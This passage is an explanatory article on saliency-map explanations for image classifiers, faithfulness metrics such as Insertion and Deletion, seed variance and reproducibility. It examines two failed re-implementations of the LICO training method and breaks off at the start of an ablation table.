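# When training methods for more faithful explanations fail to replicate

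## Faithful explanations, and what it means to reproduce a gain

Explainable AI research tries to show why a model produced a particular output. A modern image classifier is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why it labelled one photograph "wolf" and the next "husky". Most explanation methods examine the network after training without changing it. Others change how the network learns or runs to make its explanations match its decision process more closely, and many papers proposing such changes also report higher accuracy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as typical, so a method reported to improve both deserves an independent check.

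### Saliency maps

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a trained model without changing the model. For images, it is usually a saliency map, a heat map that scores each part of the image by its importance to the model's output.

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed, builds the map from the inside of the network. A convolutional network passes a picture through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids whose values show where some visual pattern (fur, say, or an ear) occurs. Grad-CAM takes the stack from the last convolutional layer. For each feature map $A^k$ it computes the gradient of the class score, that is, how much the score for "wolf" would rise if the values in that map rose slightly, and averages this gradient over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero,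 which leaves only the evidence in favour of the class:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16, one of the networks in the original experiments. Computing it requires one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, without retraining.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs no access to the classifier's internals. It hides random parts of the picture behind a mask, feeds what remains to the classifier and records the probability of the class. It repeats this with 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper network. The importance of a pixel is the average probability over the masks that left it visible. The masks start as 7 × 7 grids of ones and zeros, which the method enlarges smoothly to the size of the picture, because blacking out single pixels can disturb a classifier in ways unrelated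 to the content. One map takes thousands of passes through the network, and some maps are noisy.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

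Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. For this classifier, a saliency map that highlights the snow is faithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A map that highlights the muzzle and ears is plausible, because a person would look there, but unfaithful. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If dimming the photograph by an imperceptible amount moves the highlight from the snow to the trees without changing the prediction, the explanation is not robust.

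Ribeiro and colleagues showed the classifier to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before the students saw any explanations, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, but the result shows what a faithful explanation is for. The explanations were useful here because they made the classifier's reasoning about wolves look poor.

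Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that human ratings of explanations can measure only plausibility, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings would not need the explanation. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so will be inaccurate for some inputs.

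The relationship between robustness and faithfulness is less settled. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measure robustness by the largest ratio, within a small neighbourhood, of the distance between two explanations to the distance between their inputs. In one of their examples, a network classed a photograph and a nearly indistinguishable copy as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two saliency maps differed strikingly. If similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, at least one of those maps must be unfaithful. But a robust explanation can also be unfaithful, since a map that always marks the centre of the picture is perfectly robust and carries no information about the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not.

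### Three ways to change the model

A post-hoc map can reveal that a classifier relies on snow, but it cannot remove that reliance. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels. As Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, nothing therefore stops a model from using a background cue that happens to correlate with the label in the training data.

One remedy adds a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LICO*, add two terms to the usual classification loss:

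$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{MM} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{OT}$$

Both extra terms pull the network's internal image features towards text features from CLIP, a model that other researchers trained on pairs of images and captions. The reasoning is that a category number carries hardly any meaning, whereas a text model's features partly capture how "wolf" relates to other words. Grad-CAM builds its maps from the internal features, so better organised features should give better maps. The text part is used only during training and adds no computation afterwards.

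A more direct approach is to compute the explanation during training and penalise it for pointing to the wrong place. For the wolf classifier, a person could draw a box around each animal, and the loss would grow with the amount of saliency outside the box. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) uses a related idea, adding a loss based on the explanation's scores on two tests of faithfulness, Insertion and Deletion. But the network can satisfy a penalty on the saliency map either by no longer using the snow or by still using it in a way the map doesn't show.

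Other methods leave the trained weights alone and process the input before the model sees it. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tested one that adds random noise to the picture, removes the noise with a separate image-generating model, and passes the cleaned picture to the classifier. This should remove small adversarial changes to the picture, so that they affect neither the prediction nor the map. The method most directly targets robustness. Kurek and colleagues note that the formal definition of faithfulness behind it seems to emphasise stability alone, which departs from the usual sense of the word.

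### Insertion, Deletion and Overall

Petsiuk and colleagues test saliency maps against the model's own behaviour rather than against boxes that people have drawn around the objects. They argue that comparing maps with boxes penalises a faithful map whenever the model relies on something other than the object. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, for example, a faithful map highlights the road, which lies outside the box.

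The Deletion score is computed by removing pixels a few at a time, most salient first, and recording the probability of the class after each step. Pixels are removed by setting them to a constant value. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because the probability should fall early if the saliency map has found what the model relies on. The Insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Higher is better for this score, because the probability should rise early. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) reports an Overall score, which is Insertion minus Deletion.

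Suppose a picture has four equal patches, showing snow, the wolf's head, its body, and trees. The snow classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.10 when no patch is visible. Visible snow adds 0.60, the head 0.10, the body 0.10, and the trees nothing, so the full picture reaches 0.90. Contributions do not add up this neatly in real networks, and blurring a patch does not fully remove it. A faithful map ranks the patches snow, head, body, trees, while a plausible map ranks them head, body, snow, trees.

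| Map and test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map, Deletion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| Faithful map, Insertion | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| Plausible map, Deletion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Plausible map, Insertion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.475 |

The area is the sum of the readings, with the first and last halved, divided by the four steps. For the faithful map's Deletion score, this gives (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.275. The faithful map's Overall score is 0.725 − 0.275 = 0.45, and the plausible map's is 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05.

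Real differences are smaller. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Petsiuk and colleagues measured an Insertion score of 0.7267 and a Deletion score of 0.1076 for RISE, against 0.6766 and 0.1232 for Grad-CAM. The Overall scores are therefore about 0.62 and 0.54.

The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the model's reasoning. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred picture because a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which starts Insertion from a black image, argues that Deletion is more trustworthy because it stays closer to real pictures for longer. In its experiments, sharper maps did better on Deletion and more spread-out maps did better on Insertion, so a method can gain on one score just by changing how diffuse its maps are. It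 is also harder to rank two different models than two maps of the same model, which matters for LICO.

### Three kinds of reproduction

Researchers use "reproducible" and related terms inconsistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and sorted their uses of these terms into eight topics. The important distinction for the cases that follow is how much of the original work a new team reuses.

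The simplest check is to rerun a paper's own code on its own data. If this fails, the released material does not produce the published number. The cause may be a missing file, a newer software version, different hardware or an undocumented step, so the failure is little evidence against the idea. A successful rerun is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) stresses, the same code and data can reproduce a mistake along with the result. If test images had leaked into the training set, for example, the rerun would produce the same inflated accuracy.

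A re-implementation, in which a team writes the method's code anew from the paper, takes more work and, according to Raff and colleagues, is studied less often. When it succeeds, the gain evidently comes from the idea as described rather than from a quirk of one program. When it fails, the original result may have been wrong or lucky, the paper may leave out something essential, or the new team may have made an error. Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues failed to recover LICO's gains in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (2024), and concluded only that nobody could reproduce the paper from its text and public code as they then stood. A team can narrow down the cause by reusing any original code, writing to the authors, varying the settings it suspects, and running ablations, which remove one component of the method to see what it contributes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science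 in AI* (2024) found that outsiders are much more successful at reproducing results when authors share code along with the data.

Testing on new data or new models shows whether a finding holds beyond the conditions of the original experiment. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) uses the term generalisability failure for a finding that does not hold for a new population, period or way of measuring. The original result may still be correct for the original conditions, in which case the failure limits the claim without refuting it. That conclusion is safe only if someone has first reproduced the original result, because a team that tests only on new data and finds no effect cannot tell whether the original effect was narrow or never existed.

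### Seeds and baselines

When a neural network is trained, its starting weights and the order of the training pictures are random. A number called the seed fixes both, and the same method gives a slightly different result with another seed. Before anyone can say that a new method beats the baseline (the same model without the method), they need to know how much the baseline's results vary between seeds.

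Suppose a team trains both versions with five seeds each and gets these invented accuracies, in percent:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 0.54 |
| New method | 77.2 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 0.50 |

A paper with one run of each could report a gain of 1.5 points (78.4 against 76.9) or a loss of 1.0 (77.2 against 78.2). The means differ by 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +1.0, so the data are compatible with a useful gain, no gain or some harm. Published comparisons can be similarly uncertain. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two variants of an image classifier differed by 0.10 points over three seeds, with an interval from −0.62 to +0.82. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*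 (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found a mean gain from full fine-tuning in 23 of 30 pairings of model and benchmark, but only 5 of those gains exceeded twice the standard deviation across seeds. One pairing showed a loss of 0.060 on a single seed but an average gain of 0.059 over five seeds.

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) measured how much the accuracy of image classifiers varies with the random seed. Across 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 90.70% with a standard deviation of 0.20 and ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Across 50 runs of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Picard thinks the ImageNet variation is underestimated because all 50 runs started from the same pretrained weights. Even so, changing the seed moved ImageNet accuracy by up to 0.44 points, and a gain of half a point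 can be enough to get a paper published. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that seeds that did well on one part of the test data did practically no better than average on another, so a lucky seed does not produce a better network.

The number of seeds that a comparison needs follows from a standard formula. To detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

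$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for training with a σ of 5 points: 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3, and about 99 for a gain of 2. With Picard's 0.20 for CIFAR-10 the demands are milder. Three seeds might do for half a point (rather more in practice, since three runs give a poor estimate of σ), but a gain of 0.1 points would need 63. Halving the gain always quadruples the bill.

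Random seeds cause only part of the noise in results. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of chance at a time on five tasks. The random split of examples into training and test sets caused the most variance, and the random starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Together, the fluctuations were about as large as the typical published improvement.

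Accuracy can also vary little between training runs while other measures vary a lot. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for a score of how reliably one can prove that small input changes don't change a prediction. Picard found 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy. The spread of explanation scores therefore has to be measured separately, over repeated training runs. Petsiuk and colleagues give ± 0.0005 for RISE's Deletion score on ResNet-50, but that figure covers three rounds of random masking on one downloaded network, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

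Running more seeds does not fix an unfair comparison. Someone has to choose the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A team might run the baseline once with default settings and get 77.5%, then try ten settings for its own method and report the best result, 78.6%. If the baseline would have reached 78.4% with the same ten tries, most of the 1.1-point gain came from the search over settings, and averaging over a hundred seeds would only measure that gain more precisely. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers systems that learn to control things, found that results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations it examined. It recommends 25 to 50 trials per method as a workable compromise.

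Something similar happened in metric learning, where networks learn to place similar pictures close together. Raff and colleagues report that papers in that field introduced new layers and new optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) alongside their proposed methods, then compared the whole package with older baselines. This made the proposed methods look much better than they were. A fair baseline would have had the same layers, optimiser and amount of tuning.

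## LICO: the reported gains and two failed re-implementations

LICO (Language-Image COnsistency) adds two losses to ordinary training to make an image classifier's internal features resemble text features from CLIP. Lei and colleagues reported that it improved saliency maps on the Insertion and Deletion tests and also raised accuracy, whereas earlier methods of this kind had lowered it. Two teams at the University of Amsterdam rebuilt LICO from the paper, and neither reproduced the gains.

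### How LICO works

Training uses batches of $B$ pictures (128 for ImageNet, 64 for smaller datasets). For picture $i$, the classifier's convolutional layers produce $N$ feature maps. LICO flattens each map into a row of $d'$ numbers, which gives an $N \times d'$ matrix $F_i$. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 cells, so $N$ is 2,048 and $d'$ is 49.

The text side starts from a prompt, a short sequence of tokens:

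$$p_i = [X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_{M-1}, c_i]$$

Here $c_i$ is the name of the picture's class, such as "wolf". The $X$'s are context tokens, which are learned vectors that take the place of words. LICO uses 12 of them, so $M$ is 13. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns each token into 512 numbers, and a small trainable network reduces these to $d'$ numbers to match the length of the image features. The result is a matrix $G_i$ with $M$ rows and $d'$ columns. LICO also shuffles the context tokens at every training step.

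The first added loss is the manifold-matching loss, or matching loss for short. It compares the distances between the pictures in a batch with the distances between their prompts. LICO turns both sets of distances into shares:

$$A^F_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-D(F_i,F_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{B}\exp(-D(F_i,F_s)/\tau)}, \qquad A^G_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-D(G_i,G_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{B}\exp(-D(G_i,G_s)/\tau)}$$

$D$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Row $i$ of each matrix adds up to 1 and records how close item $i$ lies to every item in the batch, itself included. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the shares favour near neighbours. Training adjusts it too, a choice that both reproduction teams questioned. The loss is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another, between matching rows:

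$$\mathcal{L}_{MM} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} A^G_{ij}\,\log\frac{A^G_{ij}}{A^F_{ij}}$$

For example, a batch might contain three pictures, of a wolf, a husky and a lorry, with $\tau = 1$. If the wolf prompt is at distance 0 from itself, 1 from the husky prompt and 3 from the lorry prompt, its row of text shares is 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the classifier places the husky and lorry pictures both at distance 2 from the wolf picture, the row of image shares is 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The KL divergence between the rows is about 0.11. Training can reduce it by moving the husky's features closer to the wolf's and the lorry's features farther from the wolf's.

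The optimal-transport loss, or transport loss, works inside a single picture. It measures the lowest total cost of matching the picture's feature maps with the tokens of its prompt:

$$D_{OT} = \min_{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T_{nm}\,C_{nm}$$

$C_{nm}$ is the cost of pairing feature map $n$ with token $m$, which is low when the two are similar. $T_{nm}$ is the weight that the matching plan moves from the map to the token. Fletcher and colleagues note that the weights are uniform in practice, with a total of $1/N$ for each feature map and $1/M$ for each token. Computing an exact solution at every training step takes too long, so LICO uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts from the table $\exp(-C/\lambda)$ and alternately rescales its rows and columns until their totals match these weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets how evenly the plan spreads its weight. $\mathcal{L}_{OT}$ is the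 average of $D_{OT}$ over the batch.

Suppose a picture has only two feature maps, one for fur and one for snow, and its prompt has the class token "wolf" and one context token. Pairing fur with "wolf" has a cost of 0.1, and pairing snow with the context token has a cost of 0.3. The reverse pairings have costs of 0.9 and 0.8. The lowest-cost plan therefore matches fur to "wolf" and snow to the context token, for a total of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. Training then brings each map closer to its token. Lei and colleagues expect the maps most relevant to the class to become most similar to the class token, so that redundant maps disturb the saliency map less. But the loss does not stop the classifier's final layer from using the snow map.

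The total loss is the sum of the classification loss, the transport loss and 10 times the matching loss ($\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ in the earlier formula). Each training step updates the classifier, the small text network and the context tokens.

None of these formulas includes a saliency map, so better maps would have to come as a side effect of better organised features. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) introduced LICO's main rival, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which trains the network on the maps directly. CGC computes Grad-CAM maps during training and rewards the network when cropping or flipping a picture crops or flips its map in the same way, and when the map differs from those of other pictures. With CGC, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 74.60%.

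### The reported gains

On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues reported that LICO raised top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures whose highest-ranked label is correct, from 76.13% to 76.27% for ResNet-50 and from 69.76% to 69.83% for the smaller ResNet-18. The validation set has 50,000 pictures, so the gains amount to 70 and 35 pictures. They gave no spread over seeds for either figure. *ResNet strikes back* (2021), which trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds under a different recipe, found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, in line with Picard's measurement. If single LICO runs vary that much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, the same as the gain reported for ResNet-50. A gain at least that large would then occur about one time in six even if LICO had no effect.

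Part or all of LICO's 0.14-point gain could come from a different training recipe, because its accuracy baselines may have been trained elsewhere. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers a ready-trained ResNet-50 with a listed accuracy of 76.13%, and Pillai and colleagues give 76.13% and 69.76% for their own baselines. Lei and colleagues describe the baseline in their saliency experiments as a pre-trained model, and the identical decimals suggest that their accuracy baselines also came from elsewhere. Pillai and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.1, cut it tenfold every 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and used batches of 256. LICO's learning rate started at 0.03 and fell along a smooth curve, with batches of 128.

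The results on smaller datasets look stronger. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, LICO raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet (a network with fewer but broader layers) from 80.9 ± 0.18 to 82.2 ± 0.02. The gains were 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, and 0.4 points on SVHN, a set of house-number digits. Lei and colleagues attribute the larger gain on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes, which gives the text features more structure to pass on, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and gained the least.

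Much of LICO's 1.3-point gain on CIFAR-100 comes from shuffling the context tokens. Without the shuffle, Lei and colleagues measured 81.3% accuracy, 0.9 points lower than with it, so the rest of the method adds only 0.4 points.

With full training data, some of the largest gains came on pictures of closely related classes. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 82.7% on 200 species of birds and from 89.7% to 91.5% on models of cars. Lei and colleagues state that LICO consistently improved accuracy with small training sets, and accuracy rose in 15 of their 16 comparisons. In the other, the accuracy of an 18-layer network trained on 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-100 fell from 23.7% to 21.4%.

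Lei and colleagues compared five ways of computing saliency maps on ImageNet. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Group-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight or group the feature maps differently. All scores are percentages, with the baseline first.

| Saliency method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 53.5 → 57.1 | 13.3 → 15.1 | 40.2 → 42.0 |
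| Grad-CAM++ | 50.0 → 51.2 | 14.8 → 11.7 | 35.2 → 39.5 |
| RISE | 54.0 → 54.9 | 11.7 → 10.8 | 42.3 → 44.1 |
| Score-CAM | 55.1 → 55.6 | 11.5 → 11.2 | 43.6 → 44.4 |
| Group-CAM | 56.8 → 55.2 | 12.3 → 10.5 | 44.5 → 44.7 |

The Overall score rose in every row, but the Deletion score got worse for Grad-CAM and the Insertion score got worse for Group-CAM. The baseline Overall scores for RISE and Score-CAM here were calculated by subtraction. The original table swaps them, apparently by mistake, which makes Score-CAM's gain look like 2.1 points instead of 0.8 and RISE's like 0.5 instead of 1.8.

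The same table compares LICO with CGC, but it seems to mix two sets of measurements. It lists CGC's Insertion score as 52.2, below the plain baseline's 53.5, which makes it look as if CGC made the maps worse. Pillai and colleagues had measured 52.16 for CGC and 48.60 for their own baseline, an improvement of 3.6 points. Lei and colleagues most likely copied the CGC figure and measured the baseline themselves with a somewhat different procedure.

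LICO's gain also depends on the number of context tokens. The Grad-CAM Overall score was 36.3 with no context tokens, 37.7 with four, 40.3 with eight, 42.0 with twelve, 41.2 with sixteen and 41.4 with twenty. Ordinary training scored 40.2, so LICO did worse than the baseline with zero or four tokens. The headline figure is the best of the six settings. A fixed prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, scored 37.8. None of these ImageNet figures has a reported spread.

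*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey published after both failed reproductions had appeared, lists LICO as a prominent method and repeats the claim that it gives favourable interpretability at competitive accuracy.

### Two re-implementations

Fletcher and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with three seeds for each version. They also trained on 2,500 images from CIFAR-100. Training on full ImageNet took too much compute, so they used all 1,000 classes but only 20% of the images, and trained each version once. They kept the published settings, including the loss weights of 10 and 1. Lei and colleagues had released incomplete code, so Fletcher and colleagues wrote the training loop, the matching loss and the Insertion and Deletion tests themselves.

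The second team's paper is Bartak, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024), *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"*. (The journal's citation record lists Szewczyk first, so the paper is also cited under that name.) The team trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-S50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet with 64,431 training images and 752 validation images. The validation images come with masks showing which pixels belong to the object. The team used three seeds for the main ImageNet-S50 models and one for the rest. They wrote most of the code themselves but reused the published code for the transport loss. They also rescaled all features to unit length, because training was unstable otherwise.

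The table below shows the main results as percentages, with the baseline before the arrow and LICO after it. The networks and datasets differ, so only the change within a cell can be compared between columns.

| | Lei and colleagues | Fletcher and colleagues | Bartak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 80.9 → 82.2 | 78.1 → 77.3 | 74.3 → 73.1 (one seed) |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels | 32.3 → 35.5 | 28.5 → 18.6 | – |
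| Accuracy, ImageNet or part of it | 76.13 → 76.27 (all) | 49.75 → 48.18 (20% of pictures, one run) | 82.2 → 81.6 (50 classes) |
| Grad-CAM Overall, same pictures | 40.2 → 42.0 | 27.3 → 20.4 | 48.4 → 44.3 |
| Saliency on the object | 56.7 → 56.9 (peak inside a box) | 18.5 → 14.1 (overlap with a mask) | 45.9 → 39.6 (share inside a mask) |

### Accuracy

With full training sets, LICO scored below the baseline in every comparison the two teams made, but most of the gaps are small. In Fletcher and colleagues' main experiment on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 78.1 ± 0.66 for the baseline and 77.3 ± 0.90 with LICO. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −2.7 to +1.1 points. This interval includes zero and only just excludes the original gain of 1.3 points. Their ablation table reports 77.7 ± 0.08 and 77.0 ± 1.08 for what should be the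 same two conditions, which would give an interval that includes 1.3. With LICO, accuracy was also lower on Imagenette (86.8 ± 1.58, against 87.3 ± 0.74 for the baseline) and on CIFAR-10 (93.6 ± 0.29, against 93.9 ± 0.13).

The difference on ImageNet-S50 is even closer to zero. Bartak and colleagues measured 0.8218 ± 0.0132 for the baseline and 0.8160 ± 0.0027 for LICO. The difference of 0.0058 is less than half the baseline's standard deviation and amounts to about four of the 752 validation pictures.

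These results are stronger evidence that LICO brings no gain than that it does harm. All six comparisons went against LICO, which is some evidence of harm. If LICO made no difference, six independent comparisons would all fall on the same side only about 3% of the time. But these six come from two implementations, and an error in one of them would skew several results at once. A small true loss is plausible but not established.

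With a very small training set of 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-100, however, LICO lowered accuracy from 28.5 ± 0.39 to 18.6 ± 1.64, a drop about ten times the standard error of the difference. Lei and colleagues had reported a rise from 32.3% to 35.5% with a Wide ResNet in this setting, but their 18-layer network lost 2.3 points, the one exception to their reported gains. Fletcher and colleagues suspect that the original experiments with few labels included some step that the paper leaves out.

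Neither team tested LICO on full ImageNet, where its accuracy claim is weakest. Detecting a true gain of 0.14 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take about eight training runs of each version, by the formula given earlier. The teams also did not check the accuracy gains reported on the bird, car, aircraft or flower datasets.

Two smaller claims hold. Bartak and colleagues found LICO more accurate than CGC on CIFAR-100 (73.1% against 72.5%), the same order as in the original ImageNet results, though their figures come from single runs. LICO also adds no computation after training, because only the classifier remains. Training is much slower, however. ResNet-18 took 98 seconds for one pass through CIFAR-100 with LICO and 23 seconds without it.

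### Saliency maps

Fletcher and colleagues computed Insertion and Deletion scores for three saliency methods. LICO had the lower Overall score in nine of eleven comparisons, and both exceptions were on CIFAR-10.

| Overall score, baseline → LICO | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.8 → 28.2 | 9.9 → 1.7 | 41.5 → 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 → 23.6 | 6.5 → 4.2 | 40.9 → 39.9 |
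| Imagenette | 54.1 → 49.0 | 23.3 → 21.0 | 34.7 → 34.5 |
| ImageNet, 20% of pictures | 27.3 → 20.4 | 22.4 → 18.8 | – |

(For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, the original table has a baseline of 26.2, but its own Insertion and Deletion scores of 44.0 and 19.2 differ by 24.8.)

The scores are reported without spreads, but another experiment in the same paper gives an idea of the noise. Fletcher and colleagues trained a new set of CIFAR-10 models to test the temperature setting. LICO again scored higher with Grad-CAM, 30.1 to 25.8, but the baseline now scored higher with RISE, 35.7 to 34.0. The baseline's RISE score was 41.5 in the other experiment, so it differed by almost six points between experiments even though the baseline does not use LICO. Most of the gaps in the table are smaller than that. The Grad-CAM exception on CIFAR-10 may therefore be real, but the RISE exception looks like chance, and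 several of the small losses could be chance too.

The largest drop, on the ImageNet subset, is also hard to interpret. LICO's Insertion score with Grad-CAM fell from 32.6 to 24.7, but its Deletion score improved from 5.3 to 4.4. A network that gives lower probabilities throughout would produce this pattern even if its maps ranked the pixels equally well. In the original Grad-CAM result, both scores rose, which a more confident network could produce.

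On ImageNet-S50, both scores got worse. Insertion fell from 0.727 to 0.706 and Deletion rose from 0.243 to 0.263, so the Overall score dropped from 0.484 ± 0.008 to 0.443 ± 0.019. The drop is more than three times its standard error, but with only three runs per version, that is borderline evidence of a real decline. It is much stronger evidence against a gain as large as Lei and colleagues reported.

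Both teams also checked whether the maps fell on the object. Fletcher and colleagues used PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet pictures with object masks, and measured intersection over union: the overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the mask, divided by the total area that the two cover together. It fell from 0.185 ± 0.005 to 0.141 ± 0.008 over three runs. A faint map scores low on this measure even if it lies in the right place, and one of the team's example pictures has just such a map. Bartak and colleagues used a measure that ignores faintness, the share of all saliency that lies inside the mask:

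$$\text{SCH} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}}$$

$H_{ij}$ is the saliency of a pixel, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. This share fell from 0.459 ± 0.002 to 0.396 ± 0.014. In both studies the drop is about eight times its standard error, so the re-implemented method did change the maps here, but in the unwanted direction. Lei and colleagues had found a slight improvement, from 56.7% to 56.9% for Grad-CAM, on a looser test in which a map passes if its most salient point lies inside a box around the object.

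These measures concern location, and a map can move off the object without becoming less faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour in scans, with and without CGC. With CGC, the share of saliency inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%, but the results on faithfulness were mixed. The Insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the Deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third faithfulness test gave 0.57 for both networks. A fall in localization should not be interpreted as a loss of faithfulness either. The LICO-trained networks may have relied more on the background, in which case their maps correctly showed this, or the maps may have become less accurate.

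Bartak and colleagues ran two further tests on ImageNet-S50. The first measures robustness by comparing the map of a shifted and cropped picture with the shifted and cropped map of the original, where 1 means perfect agreement. LICO scored 0.901 and the baseline 0.914. On CIFAR-100, LICO scored slightly higher than the baseline, 0.485 against 0.447, while CGC, which trains for this property, reached 0.949. The second test measures how unevenly the map covers several objects of the same class in one picture. LICO raised this score from 0.216 ± 0.013 to 0.253 ± 0.024, where lower is better.

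Lei and colleagues had presented pictures with several objects as a strength of LICO. In their examples, its maps covered more of the objects but had worse Insertion and Deletion scores, which they call paradoxical. This is less paradoxical given that a map can be plausible without being faithful. A person expects the map to mark every dog in a picture, but the classifier may need only one. Lei and colleagues instead suggest that the frozen text encoder is the cause, because most ImageNet pictures contain a single object.

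Neither team saw an improvement by eye. Fletcher and colleagues found no obvious difference in their own maps or in those printed in the original paper. Bartak and colleagues noticed that LICO's maps more often highlighted the extreme edges of the image.

### The two losses separately

Lei and colleagues report that the two losses work best together. Their ablation compared ordinary training, each loss alone, and the two combined. Both reproduction teams repeated the ablation on their own datasets.

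| Accuracy (%) | Neither loss | Transport only | Matching only | Both (LICO) |
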